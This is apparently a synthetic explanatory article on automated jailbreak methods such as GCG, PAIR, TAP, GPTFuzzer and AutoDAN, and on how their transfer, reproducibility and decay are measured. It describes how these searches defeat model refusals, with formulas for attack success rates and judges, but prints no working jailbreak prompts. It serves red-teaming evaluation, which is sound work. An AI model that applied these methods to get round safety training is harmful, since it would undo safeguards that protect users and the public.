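# Do automatically generated jailbreaks work on other models and later versions? Measuring transfer, reproducibility and decay

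## How jailbreaks are generated automatically, and what can be asked of them later

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. ChatGPT users wrote the first well-known ones by hand. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes the "Do Anything Now" or DAN prompts, in which the user asks the model to play a character free of all restrictions. Since 2023, researchers have also published programs that find jailbreaks by search. Each program outputs a string of text that anyone can save and send to another model, or to the same model a year later, but they have to test whether it still works.

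A large language model first learns to predict text from a vast body of writing, much of it from the web and some of it objectionable. Its developers then train it to refuse certain requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes the traditional aim as a refusal boundary, where the model either complies in full or declines outright depending on what the user seems to intend. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns this by imitating sample answers that include refusals. In preference optimisation, it learns to favour the better of two answers. A third method trains it on written reasoning that justifies each safety decision. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared these methods on three open models and found that the choice of method changed how the model computes a refusal internally.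 Two models that refuse the same request may therefore do so in different ways, and an attack that defeats one will not necessarily defeat the other.

Yuan and colleagues consider the refusal boundary brittle because it depends on a prompt's apparent intent, and a prompt can hide its real intent. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5 with the method described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, which rewards safe and helpful answers regardless of how the prompt looks. A model trained this way may answer only the harmless part of a dangerous question, so the absence of a refusal is poor evidence that an attack succeeded.

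Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *GPTFUZZER*, argue for automating the search for jailbreaks when testing models before release, because writing prompts by hand takes skill and time, people overlook weaknesses, and nobody can keep up with every new model and version. Automation also helps research, since other people can run the same program under the same conditions. But it makes misuse easier too, because an automated attack scales and its user needs no understanding of language models, as Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) point out in *Tree of Attacks*.

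### Three kinds of search

The best-known procedure is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG leaves the request as it is and appends a suffix, a string of tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads text) that often means nothing to a human reader. The search runs over those tokens. It needs a number to improve, and "harmfulness of the answer" is hard to turn into one, so GCG uses a stand-in: the probability that the model opens its answer with an affirmative sentence that repeats the request. If x is the request plus suffix and y is that opening, the program tries to minimise

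L(x) = −log p(y | x).

In each round, the program uses the gradient of L to estimate how replacing each token would change L, and shortlists the most promising single-token replacements. It then computes L exactly for a random sample from the shortlist, keeps the best replacement and starts the next round. The attack relies on the model continuing to comply once it has begun to agree.

GCG changes one step of an earlier method, AutoPrompt. It compares replacements at all positions in the string, whereas AutoPrompt chooses one position first. Zou and colleagues tested how often each method could make Vicuna, an open chat model, output exact harmful strings, using the same number of evaluations per round. GCG succeeded on 88% of the strings and AutoPrompt on 25%. This matters for any claim to have rerun a published procedure, because a small difference in the code can produce a very different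 result.

A second family of methods searches for whole prompts in ordinary language, using another language model to write them. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, in which an attacker model drafts a prompt and the model under attack replies. A judge, which may be a model or a set of rules, then decides whether the reply is a jailbreak. If it is not, the prompt, reply and verdict go back to the attacker model, which drafts another prompt. PAIR often needed fewer than twenty queries, whereas GCG used about 256,000 per request in the same comparison. However, PAIR was not reliable across models: on a set of 100 harmful requests, it succeeded on 88% with Vicuna, 4% with Llama-2 and none with Claude 2.1.

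TAP, the method of Mehrotra and colleagues, extends PAIR. In each round, the attacker model writes several variants of a prompt, and an evaluator model discards the unpromising ones before they reach the target model. After the target replies, the highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round. PAIR amounts to TAP with a single branch. Against GPT-4 Turbo, TAP succeeded on 84% of requests, compared with 48% for a version without branching. Without the discarding step, TAP did nearly as well but sent almost twice as many queries.

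The third family creates new prompts by altering and recombining old ones. GPTFuzzer, by Yu and colleagues, borrows from fuzzing, a software-testing technique that feeds a program altered inputs until one causes a fault. GPTFuzzer starts from handwritten templates with a slot for the request. It picks a template, alters the wording, inserts a request and sends the result. If a judging model counts the reply as a success, the altered template joins the pool used in later rounds. AutoDAN, by Liu and colleagues, starts with variants of a handwritten prompt, swaps sentences between them, substitutes words and keeps the highest-scoring variants for the next generation. It scores them as GCG does, by the probability that the reply opens affirmatively. The resulting prompts still read like normal prose, which helps them get past filters that reject improbable strings.

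Jailbreaks derived from handwritten prompts can be easier to block than those built from the request alone. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared 17 attack methods on eight models, then placed various defences in front of the models. One defence, a small classifier called Prompt-Guard, cut the success of nearly all the attacks derived from handwritten prompts to about zero. TAP, which starts from the bare request, still had an attack success rate (the share of requests on which the attack works) of 0.59.

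All of these procedures date from 2023, and evaluators still use them. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) cites GCG and TAP as examples of their types, and *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) tests with PAIR and AutoDAN, among others. Some newer methods never query the model under attack. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) includes in its classification a class of methods that output one crafted prompt in a single pass.

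### What a search needs and what it yields

Procedures differ in how much access to the model they need. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, calls access black-box when the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, white-box when the attacker has the parameters, architecture and gradients, and gray-box when the interface also returns limited signals such as output token probabilities.

| Procedure | Searches over | Feedback | Usual label | Starts from handwritten jailbreaks? |
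|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Tokens of a suffix | Gradients, probability of an affirmative opening | White-box | No |
| PAIR | Whole prompts, one line of revision | Replies and a judge's verdicts | Black-box | No |
| TAP | Whole prompts, several branches | Replies and an evaluator's scores | Black-box | No |
| GPTFuzzer | Templates with a slot for the request | A judging model's verdicts | Black-box | Yes |
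| AutoDAN | Sentences and words of a prompt | Probability of an affirmative opening | White-box | Yes |

Papers sometimes label the same attack differently. LAA, which adds a suffix found by random search to a prompt template, is black-box according to Chu and colleagues but gray-box in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*. It is safer to check which signals an attack uses, and whether the model to be tested provides them, than to rely on the label. White-box access also permits attacks that alter the model's parameters or internal activations, as *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) notes. Those attacks produce no prompt that could be tried on a second model.

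An evaluator who can reach a model only through an interface cannot run GCG on it, but can search for an attack on an open model and send the result to the closed one. The open model, on which the attack was found, is the source model, and the closed model, on which it is tested, is the target model. (Papers on attack methods often use "target" for the model under attack during the search, which in a transfer test is the source.) PAIR's attacker model is neither, since it only writes the prompts. The target may also include defences outside the model. Zou and colleagues suspected that Claude's chat interface screened the text of a request before the model received it, while the programming interface did not, so the same prompt could meet different defences under the same model name.

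Attacks also differ in how many requests they work with. PAIR and TAP write a separate prompt for each request, whereas a universal attack is a single text that works with many. Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix over 25 harmful requests at once, then attached it to 100 requests not used in the search. It worked on 98% of them with Vicuna, and a suffix made the same way for Llama-2 worked on 84%. These figures measure success with new requests on the same model, while transfer means success on new models. An attack can be universal without transferring, and the reverse is also possible. Universality matters for storage because a stored universal suffix can be attached to requests written later, whereas prompt-specific attacks cover only the requests they were made for.

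### The text and the procedure

After a successful search, the evaluator has a stored attack, which is a fixed text, and the attack procedure that produced it. The evaluator can replay the attack by sending the stored text unchanged to a model, or regenerate it by running the procedure again on the model being tested.

Replaying saved jailbreaks takes much less time than running the search again. Chu and colleagues timed the searches on their 160 test questions. GCG took 2,162 minutes on average, about a day and a half, and even GPTFuzzer took more than five hours. They offer these times only as rough guides, since calls to outside services slowed some of the methods, but such long searches help explain why people would rather keep the output than repeat the work. Setting up somebody else's procedure also takes time, though less than it used to. Fang and colleagues built a system of AI agents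 that turns a paper on jailbreaking into runnable code in 28 minutes on average.

A saved jailbreak can stop working while the procedure that generated it still finds others. Zou and colleagues told the affected companies about their attack before publication, and wrote that the printed examples "will likely cease to function", although it was unclear to them how anyone could fix the underlying problem. A developer can train a model to refuse a particular string, or block the string with a filter, without fixing the weakness that the search exploited. A failed replay is therefore evidence of little more than that this text does not work on this model.

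Failure to regenerate a jailbreak for a new model is better evidence of resistance than failure of the old text, but the search may have stopped too early, or the procedure may suit that model badly. For the methods that Fang and colleagues classify as single-pass, regenerating a jailbreak differs little from replaying the old one, because a method that takes no feedback from the model under test is unlikely to produce a different text for a new model.

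### Three questions to put to an attack

A jailbreak that worked once may fail when the same text is sent to the same model again, because a model usually picks its words partly at random. When Zou and colleagues tested their suffixes on Google's PaLM-2, they left this randomness on, collected eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied. Someone who replays the same suffixes and reads only one reply per prompt should expect a lower success rate because of the different counting alone.

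Jailbreaks generated against one model sometimes work on others. Chao and colleagues took the prompts that PAIR had found against GPT-4 and tried them on other models. On Vicuna 71% of them worked, but on Llama-2 only 2% did. The low figure for Llama-2 may not be due to the prompts alone, since PAIR did hardly better when it attacked Llama-2 directly. Suffixes have also transferred between models, including from open models to commercial ones, at rates that varied widely with the target.

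An update to a model can block a jailbreak but leave a close variant of it effective. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a handwritten template that worked on an older version of GPT-3.5 failed on an updated one. After they added some text to the beginning, the template worked on both. They chose this single case to motivate a method, and they describe a simple addition with no search behind it, so the example doesn't show how often such repairs succeed.

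Chu and colleagues followed more attacks for longer, testing them every two weeks. In mid-February, when the name GPT-3.5 began to point to a newer version of the model, most of the handwritten prompts stopped working, while results for GPTFuzzer, PAIR and TAP stayed fairly steady. In describing these tests, they do not say whether each round reused the old prompts or searched for new ones. If they reused the old prompts, the machine-generated ones still worked after the update, and a stored set of them would have kept some of its value as a test. If they searched again each time, the steady results show only that the search methods still worked, and the stored prompts may have failed along with the handwritten ones.

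## Defining success before measuring transfer

A claim that a jailbreak transfers depends on counts of successes on the source model and on the target, but researchers count successes differently. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reviewed the literature and found that papers often define "attack success rate" (ASR) ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. Two papers can therefore report very different rates for the same attack on the same model, and an apparent drop from one model to another may come from a difference in counting methods.

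### How many attempts an attack gets

Take n harmful requests and let the attack collect up to K replies to each. A request counts as a success if the judge accepts at least one of its replies:

ASR(K) = (requests with at least one successful reply among K) / n.

When K, the number of attempts allowed, is 1, the success rate measures how often a single attempt works. Raising K to 50 measures how often someone gets through at least once in fifty attempts, which is a different risk and usually a much higher rate.

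Suppose that each reply to a given request succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the other replies. Then

P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, calculate the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts (K = 90) when each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding (p = 0.01). The chance that all 90 fail is 0.99^90, or about 0.40, so the chance of at least one success is about 60%.

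Attempts aren't independent when an attack learns from earlier replies, as PAIR does, because the probability of success, p, then changes from one attempt to the next. They also aren't independent when the evaluator turns off the randomness in the model's choice of words, because later replies will then mostly repeat the first.

Even where independence holds, the formula applies to one request at a time, and it is a mistake to put the average p of a whole set into it. Imagine 100 requests, of which one always succeeds and 99 never do. The average p is 1%, but ninety attempts at each request still give an ASR of 1%, nowhere near 60%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) deals with such differences by treating each request's p as a draw from a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The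 method estimates the parameters from a few attempts per request and then predicts the ASR for a larger number N. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) gives the prediction as

ASR(N) = 1 − B(α, β + N) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function. With α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, for example, the average p is again 1%, but the predicted ASR for ninety attempts is about 21%. The prediction is only as good as the curve. In the data of *Depth, Not Breadth*, some requests succeeded on nearly every draw and a long tail succeeded rarely, and no single Beta distribution has that shape. Where the evaluator can afford it, running all N attempts is safer than extrapolating from a few.

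Differences in K have made some published comparisons misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues examine one from 2023, in which Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG on a Llama 2 model. Generation Exploitation leaves the prompt unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. Huang and colleagues sampled 392 replies per request for this method and counted a success if any one of them worked, but they sampled only one reply for GCG. With 392 tries, even a request with p = 0.01 succeeds 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues ran a version of the experiment with 49 replies at each setting. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 0.2 at all but the most random settings, while the any-of-49 rate rose with the randomness, so most of Generation Exploitation's advantage seems to have come from the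 extra attempts.

They also sent Llama 2 Chu and colleagues' 160 test questions with no attack, fifty times each, at a very high temperature (the setting that controls randomness). At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the questions. The best of the 17 attacks in Chu and colleagues' study reached 88% on this model, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but anyone who reports an any-of-K rate should first show that the attack beats sending the plain question K times.

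Reporting only the best of several versions of an attack raises a similar problem. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that other settings of PAIR broke requests that the best single setting did not. The best setting's ASR shows how well one fixed attack can do, but a developer who wants to know how many requests PAIR can break with any setting needs the results for all of them.

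### What the request achieves without the attack

Some requests succeed on their own, and an attack should get no credit for them. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, therefore report a baseline-adjusted ASR:

ΔASR = ASR with the attack − ASR without it.

This measures what the attack adds. The two terms need the same requests, judge, settings and number of attempts. Otherwise, an attack given five attempts per request, compared with a baseline given one, would gain from the four extra attempts as well as from its text.

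The adjustment matters most when the requests are mild. In the study by Chu and colleagues, the unaltered questions succeeded 31% of the time on Llama 2 and 52% on Vicuna, with one reply each. Chouldechova and colleagues read the questions and found that many were harmless, such as one about how adult websites charge for subscriptions. They thought that only one of the ten questions on political activities would clearly require a model to break OpenAI's policy to answer it. Subtracting the baseline removes the credit for such answers, but harmless questions still don't test safety, so the evaluator has to read the requests.

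Meade and colleagues set negative differences to zero, which makes a table easier to read, but it is better to keep the sign. A suffix can confuse a model into giving a worse answer than it would give to the bare request, and a zero hides that. Setting negative differences to zero also biases averages upwards. An attack with no effect will come out slightly negative in some tests and slightly positive in others by chance, and if only the negative results become zero, the average is positive.

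### Who decides that a reply is a success

The simplest judge is a list of phrases that models use when they refuse. A reply that contains none of them counts as a success. This method takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it only checks for familiar refusals, so it also counts a string of nonsense as a success.

A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to sort replies into harmful and harmless. Meade and colleagues used one called Llama Guard. Another comes with HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. Classifiers can recognise harmful content in many kinds of replies, but they may do badly on kinds of text missing from their training data.

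A third option is to give a general-purpose language model written instructions for grading, known as a rubric. The best-known rubric comes from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, who had tried to reproduce a published attack and got mostly vacuous or incoherent replies. The StrongREJECT judge reads the original request and the reply, then decides whether the reply is a refusal (1 or 0) and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling the two ratings to run from 0 to 1, it computes

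score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

A refusal scores 0 whatever else it contains. If a reply does not refuse and gets 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness, those ratings are rescaled to 0.75 and 0.5, and their average, 0.625, is the score. Evaluators who need a yes-or-no result often set the threshold at 0.5. The rubric measures whether an answer looks useful, which is a better proxy for harm than whether it lacks an apology, but a convincing answer can still be wrong.

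To test the judges, Souly and colleagues collected human ratings for 1,361 replies to jailbreak attempts. On a scale from 0 to 1, refusal-word matching scored the replies 0.48 higher on average than people did, while OpenAI's moderation tool scored them 0.16 lower. The average scores from the StrongREJECT rubric and the HarmBench classifier were both within 0.02 of the human average.

Word matching overrates jailbreaks partly because the text that prevents a refusal can also make the model less competent. Souly and colleagues showed this by testing 37 kinds of jailbreak on Dolphin, a model that rarely refuses because its makers removed its safety training. The jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals in ordinary models tended to get worse answers from Dolphin.

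An automated judge that agrees with people in one test may not agree with them in the next. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for replies from four open models under five kinds of attack, including GCG and PAIR. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four judges, including the HarmBench classifier, did little better than guessing. Combining the judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests they agreed on the wrong label.

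This result looks worse than it would in an ordinary evaluation, because people labelled only replies that a version of the StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded most plain refusals, which any judge can recognise. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that a judge combining three evaluators did much better, agreeing with human labels on 89.0% of 600 jailbreak attempts. But the same judge missed 33% of the real jailbreaks in biology, compared with 11.4% in cyber security. An evaluator testing biology requests could not learn this from a single accuracy figure.

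Changing the judge can also affect results more than many attacks do. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-message attacks, compared two recent judge models and found that the attack success rates measured with each differed by about 30% for two of the target models.

These errors can look like a failure to transfer. If α is now the true success rate, a judge will on average report

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

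where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge accepts and FPR is the share of failures that it accepts by mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally vulnerable models, each with α = 0.5, and a judge that is right about 80% of the replies from both. Because the judge makes a different mixture of mistakes on each model, it reports an ASR of 60% for one and 46% for the other. (A judge that accepts 90% of successes and 30% of failures on the first model, and 76% and 16% on the second, would produce these figures.) If the first were the source and the second the target, the evaluator would see a loss of 14 points where none exists. Checking the judge against human labels separately for each model is the way to catch this.

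More attempts make the problem worse, because an any-of-K count gives the judge K chances to make a false positive. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed replies and its errors are independent, it would count 39.5% of requests as successes after fifty replies each, even if every reply had failed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found the same effect in real data. In one comparison, Best-of-N, an attack that sends many randomly altered copies of a request, had the highest ASR, but it fell to last place when the researchers multiplied each ASR by the judge's precision (the share of its accepted replies that people also consider harmful). This correction can only lower a score, because it ignores successes that the judge missed. For the biology requests in *AI Security Leaderboard*, those missed successes would have been the larger error.

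### Eight attacks under three judges

Nguyen and colleagues compared the effects of judge and budget in one set of experiments. They ran eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using the same 50 requests throughout, and used three judges to measure success. The first was a word matcher that looked for refusal phrases. The second was a classifier from Huang and colleagues, trained on human preferences between pairs of answers. The third was another model, Qwen3-30B, which followed the StrongREJECT instructions and counted scores above 0.5 as successes.

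There were five attacks besides GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN. One translates the request into languages with little training data. DeepInception puts the request inside a layered science-fiction story, and PAP rephrases it persuasively. An in-context attack puts examples of harmful exchanges before the request, and a rewriting attack has the target model itself rephrase it. The table pools the three models, so each percentage is a share of 150 request-model pairs.

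| Attack | Most replies generated per request | Refusal words | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 4 | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 9 | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 25 | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception | 1 | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 1 | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | 1 | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| PAP | 5 | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| In-context attack | 1 | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
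| No attack | 1 | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Of the attacks, translation scores highest with the word matcher and lowest with the rubric. Nguyen and colleagues examined the final replies from Vicuna that the classifier's selection step had chosen, and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English. Such a reply doesn't refuse the request, but it doesn't help with it either. The rubric is plainly more accurate here, but it isn't always stricter than the other judges, since DeepInception scores 0% with the classifier and 37.3% with the rubric.

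Pooling also hides large differences between models. By the rubric, AutoDAN succeeded on 64% of requests with Vicuna, 46% with Qwen3 and none with Llama 2. The unaltered requests succeeded 24% of the time with Vicuna and never with the other two, so AutoDAN's baseline-adjusted figure for Vicuna is 40 points.

The second experiment changed how many replies each attack could use. In the main test on Vicuna, the rewriting attack ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each and scored 64% by the rubric, while DeepInception used a single reply and scored 32%. Nguyen and colleagues then limited each attack to at most five replies by cutting rewriting to one search and giving DeepInception five replies. Rewriting fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%, turning a 32-point lead for rewriting into a 50-point lead for DeepInception. The number of replies may not account for the whole change,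 because rewriting also went from five starting points to one.

In a third experiment, they sent the 50 requests to Llama 2 without any attack, 100 times each, at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. With one reply per request, all three judges had scored the model at 0%. With 100 replies, the ASR was 100% by refusal words, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the rubric. One of the researchers read the replies informally and estimated roughly 42%. Some of the accepted replies were incoherent text that merely contained words from the request. Still, if the lower figures are about right, a single refusal is weak evidence of what the model will do when somebody keeps asking.

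These experiments are good evidence that rankings depend on the procedure, but they don't reliably show which attack is best. Nguyen and colleagues adapted the attacks to their own models and computing resources, so the scores don't reproduce those of the original papers. The attacks also had unequal budgets in the main test. Nobody had checked the Qwen3 judge against human labels for this task. The same model also wrote the PAP prompts and guided the PAIR search, which may have favoured prompts it would later score highly. The researchers did not repeat the complete experiment, so they don't claim statistical significance. Their sample was also narrow, with three small models and 50 requests.

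### Average score and best score

A yes-or-no count throws away the difference between a prompt that works on almost every try and one that works once in ten. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, keep that difference by collecting m = 10 replies to each prompt and scoring each with the StrongREJECT judge. From the ten scores they calculate two measures:

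strength = (score₁ + score₂ + … + score₁₀) / 10

success = the highest of the ten scores.

Strength describes the reply a user can expect on average. A prompt counts as successful if its highest score in ten tries is at least 0.5, so success describes the model's worst reply.

Suppose one prompt gets six replies scoring 0.75 and four refusals from the source model, and one reply scoring 0.75 and nine refusals from the target. Its success score is 0.75 on both models, so it appears to have transferred perfectly, but its strength has dropped from 0.45 to 0.075. Both descriptions are correct, and which one to use depends on whether a single harmful answer is enough to matter.

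The best score tends to rise as the evaluator collects more replies, for the same reason that ASR(K) does, so it means little without the value of m. The average doesn't tend to rise, but it combines how often the model answers with how useful the answers are. Ten half-useful answers have a strength of 0.5, and so does a mix of five perfect answers and five refusals. Angell and colleagues use strength on the source model to predict success on the target, so it is worth storing the individual scores with each prompt.

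### Transfer rates, and the prompts that enter them

A transfer rate looks only at prompts that worked on the source:

transfer rate from i to j = (prompts that succeed on both i and j) / (prompts that succeed on i).

*SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition under the name "transfer attack success rate". It measures the share of prompts that worked on the source model that also work on the target. The ASR of the whole set on the target differs because it also includes prompts that failed on the source.

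With several models, the rates form a transfer matrix, with a row for each source and a column for each target. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) reports one with large models as sources and small ones as targets. The rates between two models can differ by direction. If 100 prompts break model A, 20 break model B and 15 break both, the transfer rate is 15% from A to B and 75% from B to A. The denominators also matter, because an attack that broke only two requests on its source, and both again on the target, would have a transfer rate of 100%.

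The choice of prompts also affects the results. Suppose an evaluator searches for jailbreaks on a source model and keeps sixty, each for a different request, because each succeeded once. She then sends every prompt once more to the source and once to the target, and also sends the target the sixty bare requests. Of the jailbreak prompts, 42 succeed on the source and 15 on the target. Three of the bare requests also succeed on the target. These invented figures are enough to calculate most of the measures.

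| Measure | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source ASR when chosen | 60/60 | 100% | None, since the choice guarantees it |
| Source ASR on retest, K = 1 | 42/60 | 70% | How often do the kept prompts work again? |
| Target ASR, K = 1 | 15/60 | 25% | How often do they work on the other model? |
| Baseline-adjusted target ASR | 15/60 − 3/60 | 20 points | How much do they add to the bare requests there? |
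| Transfer rate after one source success | 15/60 | 25% | What share of the original successes carries over? |
| Transfer rate after source success on retest | (successes on both)/42 | 0% to 36% | What share of the repeated successes carries over? |

The last rate is a range because the totals do not show which prompts succeeded on which model. All 15 successes on the target might be among the 42 prompts that worked again on the source, or none might be. Calculating the exact rate requires a record of each prompt's result on each model. The evaluator also cannot compare the adjusted 20 points with the 70% on the source, because she never sent the bare requests to the source. Measuring strength and best score would require several scored replies per prompt.

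If she compares the target with the original search, success appears to fall from 100% to 25%, a loss of 75 points. Compared with the retest, it falls from 70% to 25%, a loss of 45 points. The other 30 points are unrelated to the target, because success had already dropped by that much when the prompts were retested on the source model. A transfer matrix should therefore show 70% in the cell where the source and target are the same model. Entering 100% there by definition makes the drop to every other model in the row look larger than it is.

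The 30 points come from choosing prompts by their past successes. A search tries many prompts, and a weak one that works one time in ten will sometimes succeed by chance on the test that decides whether it is kept. The evaluator keeps it and discards equally weak prompts that failed. When she retests the prompts she kept, the weak ones usually fail, so the overall success rate falls even though neither the prompts nor the model has changed.

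In practice the drop can be much larger than in the invented example. *Can Large Language Models Automatically Jailbreak GPT-4V?* (2024) describes a test in which 54 of 1,200 generated prompts succeeded on the first try. When the researchers tried each of those 54 another 64 times, only three succeeded more than 70% of the time. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) took prompts that had worked once and sent each to the same model 100 more times at a temperature of 1. The text prompts succeeded only about 30% of the time on average, ranging from 15% on Gemini Pro to 46% on Claude Sonnet. An evaluator who replayed such prompts on a second model and saw 30% succeed might report that 70% had failed to transfer, even though the prompts would have done no better on the original model.

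The simplest remedy is to choose prompts using one set of replies, then measure their success on both models using new replies, with the same settings, judge and number of attempts. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) goes further and counts only reliable prompts. Its "carry-over rate" is the share of prompts succeeding at least nine times in ten on the first model that also do so on the second. This excludes most prompts that were merely lucky, but it also excludes weaker jailbreaks, which may still matter to a developer whose users can try repeatedly. With only ten replies per prompt, a prompt with a true success rate of 80% will still pass the nine-in-ten test 38% of the time, so even the selected prompts need a fresh test on the first model.

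## Reproducing a published attack on its original model

Before testing whether a published attack works on a second model, an evaluator needs to know whether it still works on the first. She can resend the published prompts, rerun the original code, or write new code from the paper's description. Researchers call all three "reproducing" an attack, but each tests something different, so the possible causes of a failure depend on which one she used.

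### Replay, rerun and reimplementation

The evaluator starts by replaying the attack, because this takes the least work. She sends the stored prompts, several times each, to the same snapshot, a dated version of the model whose weights the provider means to keep fixed. If the model's original replies are available, she should grade them with her own judge before she sends anything, because any disagreement with the published verdicts can then only come from the judging. If her judge agrees with those verdicts but the prompts now fail, either they succeeded by luck the first time or something about the target has changed, such as the weights, a filter, or the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model).

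Next, she runs the published code on the same model to search for new prompts. If the old prompts still work but the code finds few new ones, the cause may be chance or a missing part of the original set-up. PAIR, for example, needs an attacker model and a judge, and the provider may have changed or withdrawn either. If the old prompts fail but the code finds new ones, the procedure still works.

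Reimplementation comes last, and it tests whether the paper describes the attack fully enough for someone else to build it. If the original code works and the new code doesn't, either the paper left something out or the new code contains a mistake. An evaluator who starts with reimplementation and gets a low success rate can't tell whether the attack is weak or she made a mistake. Sometimes she has to start there because the paper doesn't come with usable code.

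### Thirty attacks rebuilt by software agents

Fang and colleagues reimplemented 30 attacks with Jailbreak Foundry, their system of AI agents that turns papers into code. A planning agent reads the paper, including its appendices, and writes a specification with the exact prompts, default settings and order of steps. A coding agent writes the program, and an auditing agent compares it with the specification line by line and asks for corrections until it finds no deviation or reaches the limit on rounds. For 22 of the attacks, the agents could also consult the original code to settle details missing from the paper. The agents did not run that code, so all 30 results come from reimplementations.

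Each rebuilt attack then went through the test in its own paper, with the same set of requests, the same named model, the same attack settings and, where practical, the same judge. If a paper reported several configurations, Fang and colleagues chose the one in its main results table with the most recent GPT model. They then calculated

gap = reproduced ASR − published ASR.

The gaps between the reproduced and published success rates averaged +0.26 percentage points and ranged from −16 to +20. The mean absolute gap was 5.7 points, or 5.9 when recalculated from the printed success rates, because three of the printed gaps do not match the rates beside them. Eighteen of the reproduced rates were within five points of the published ones, and six differed by more than ten.

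The near-zero mean gap of +0.26 is a biased estimate of how reproducible jailbreak papers are. Overshoots and undershoots cancel in the mean, and Fang and colleagues treated the two differently. When a rebuilt attack fell more than ten points short, they had another agent look for the cause and revise the code, then tested it again and kept the revision if it did no worse. They had no similar step for attacks that overshot by ten points. Six attacks were revised and retested, and their mean gap shrank from −16.2 to −7.6. An improvement of 8.6 points on six attacks adds about 1.7 points to the mean of thirty, so without it the overall gap would have been about −1.5. Keeping the better of two noisy results also raises the average slightly, even when the revision has no effect.

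A score above the published one is also a failure to reproduce it. The largest such gap, +20, was for the SATA-MLM attack. Fang and colleagues attribute it partly to stronger retries in their version, which left fewer invalid attempts. Their version is therefore an improved attack, and its higher score shouldn't offset another attack's shortfall.

The choice of papers limits the result further. Fang and colleagues included only papers with results on AdvBench, the set of requests released with GCG, or on the requests in *JailbreakBench* (2024), a public benchmark that also stores jailbreak prompts. They left out white-box attacks such as GCG, which Meade and colleagues could replicate only in part. All but two of the 30 tests used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and Fang and colleagues don't give dated snapshots for either. If OpenAI had changed the model since the original test, the rates could match because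 two differences cancelled out, such as a more resistant model and a more effective implementation. Fang and colleagues also replaced the human graders with GPT-4o in three of the tests.

Reproductions had higher success rates when the original code was available. Calculated from the rates in the paper, the mean gap was about +2.0 points for the 22 attacks with code and −4.5 for the eight without it. The second group is small, and two of its attacks are variants of the same one, but a direct comparison also found higher rates with code. Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the code as well. The mean ASR was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. For GTA, a complicated multi-turn attack, the code added 48.6 points. They picked some of the five for their large overshoots, so the average difference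 may exaggerate how much code usually helps. They think it helps mostly with low-level details, such as unstated defaults and the exact output format.

The result also depends on the model used to rebuild the attack. When Fang and colleagues switched their planning model to Kimi-K2.5, the reproduced ASR for GTA fell from 100% to 46%, even with the same paper and reference code. Someone who had seen only the 46% might have thought the original result was exaggerated.

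Code that is faithful to the original attack doesn't guarantee a matching success rate either. Fang and colleagues compared four rebuilt attacks with the originals by hand and scored each one's fidelity out of 16. TrojFill scored 15 but fell more than six points short of its published success rate, while ABJ scored 12 and came within five points of its own. The researchers suspect that TrojFill's shortfall is due more to the conditions the program ran under than to the attack's logic.

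### The same thirty attacks on ten models

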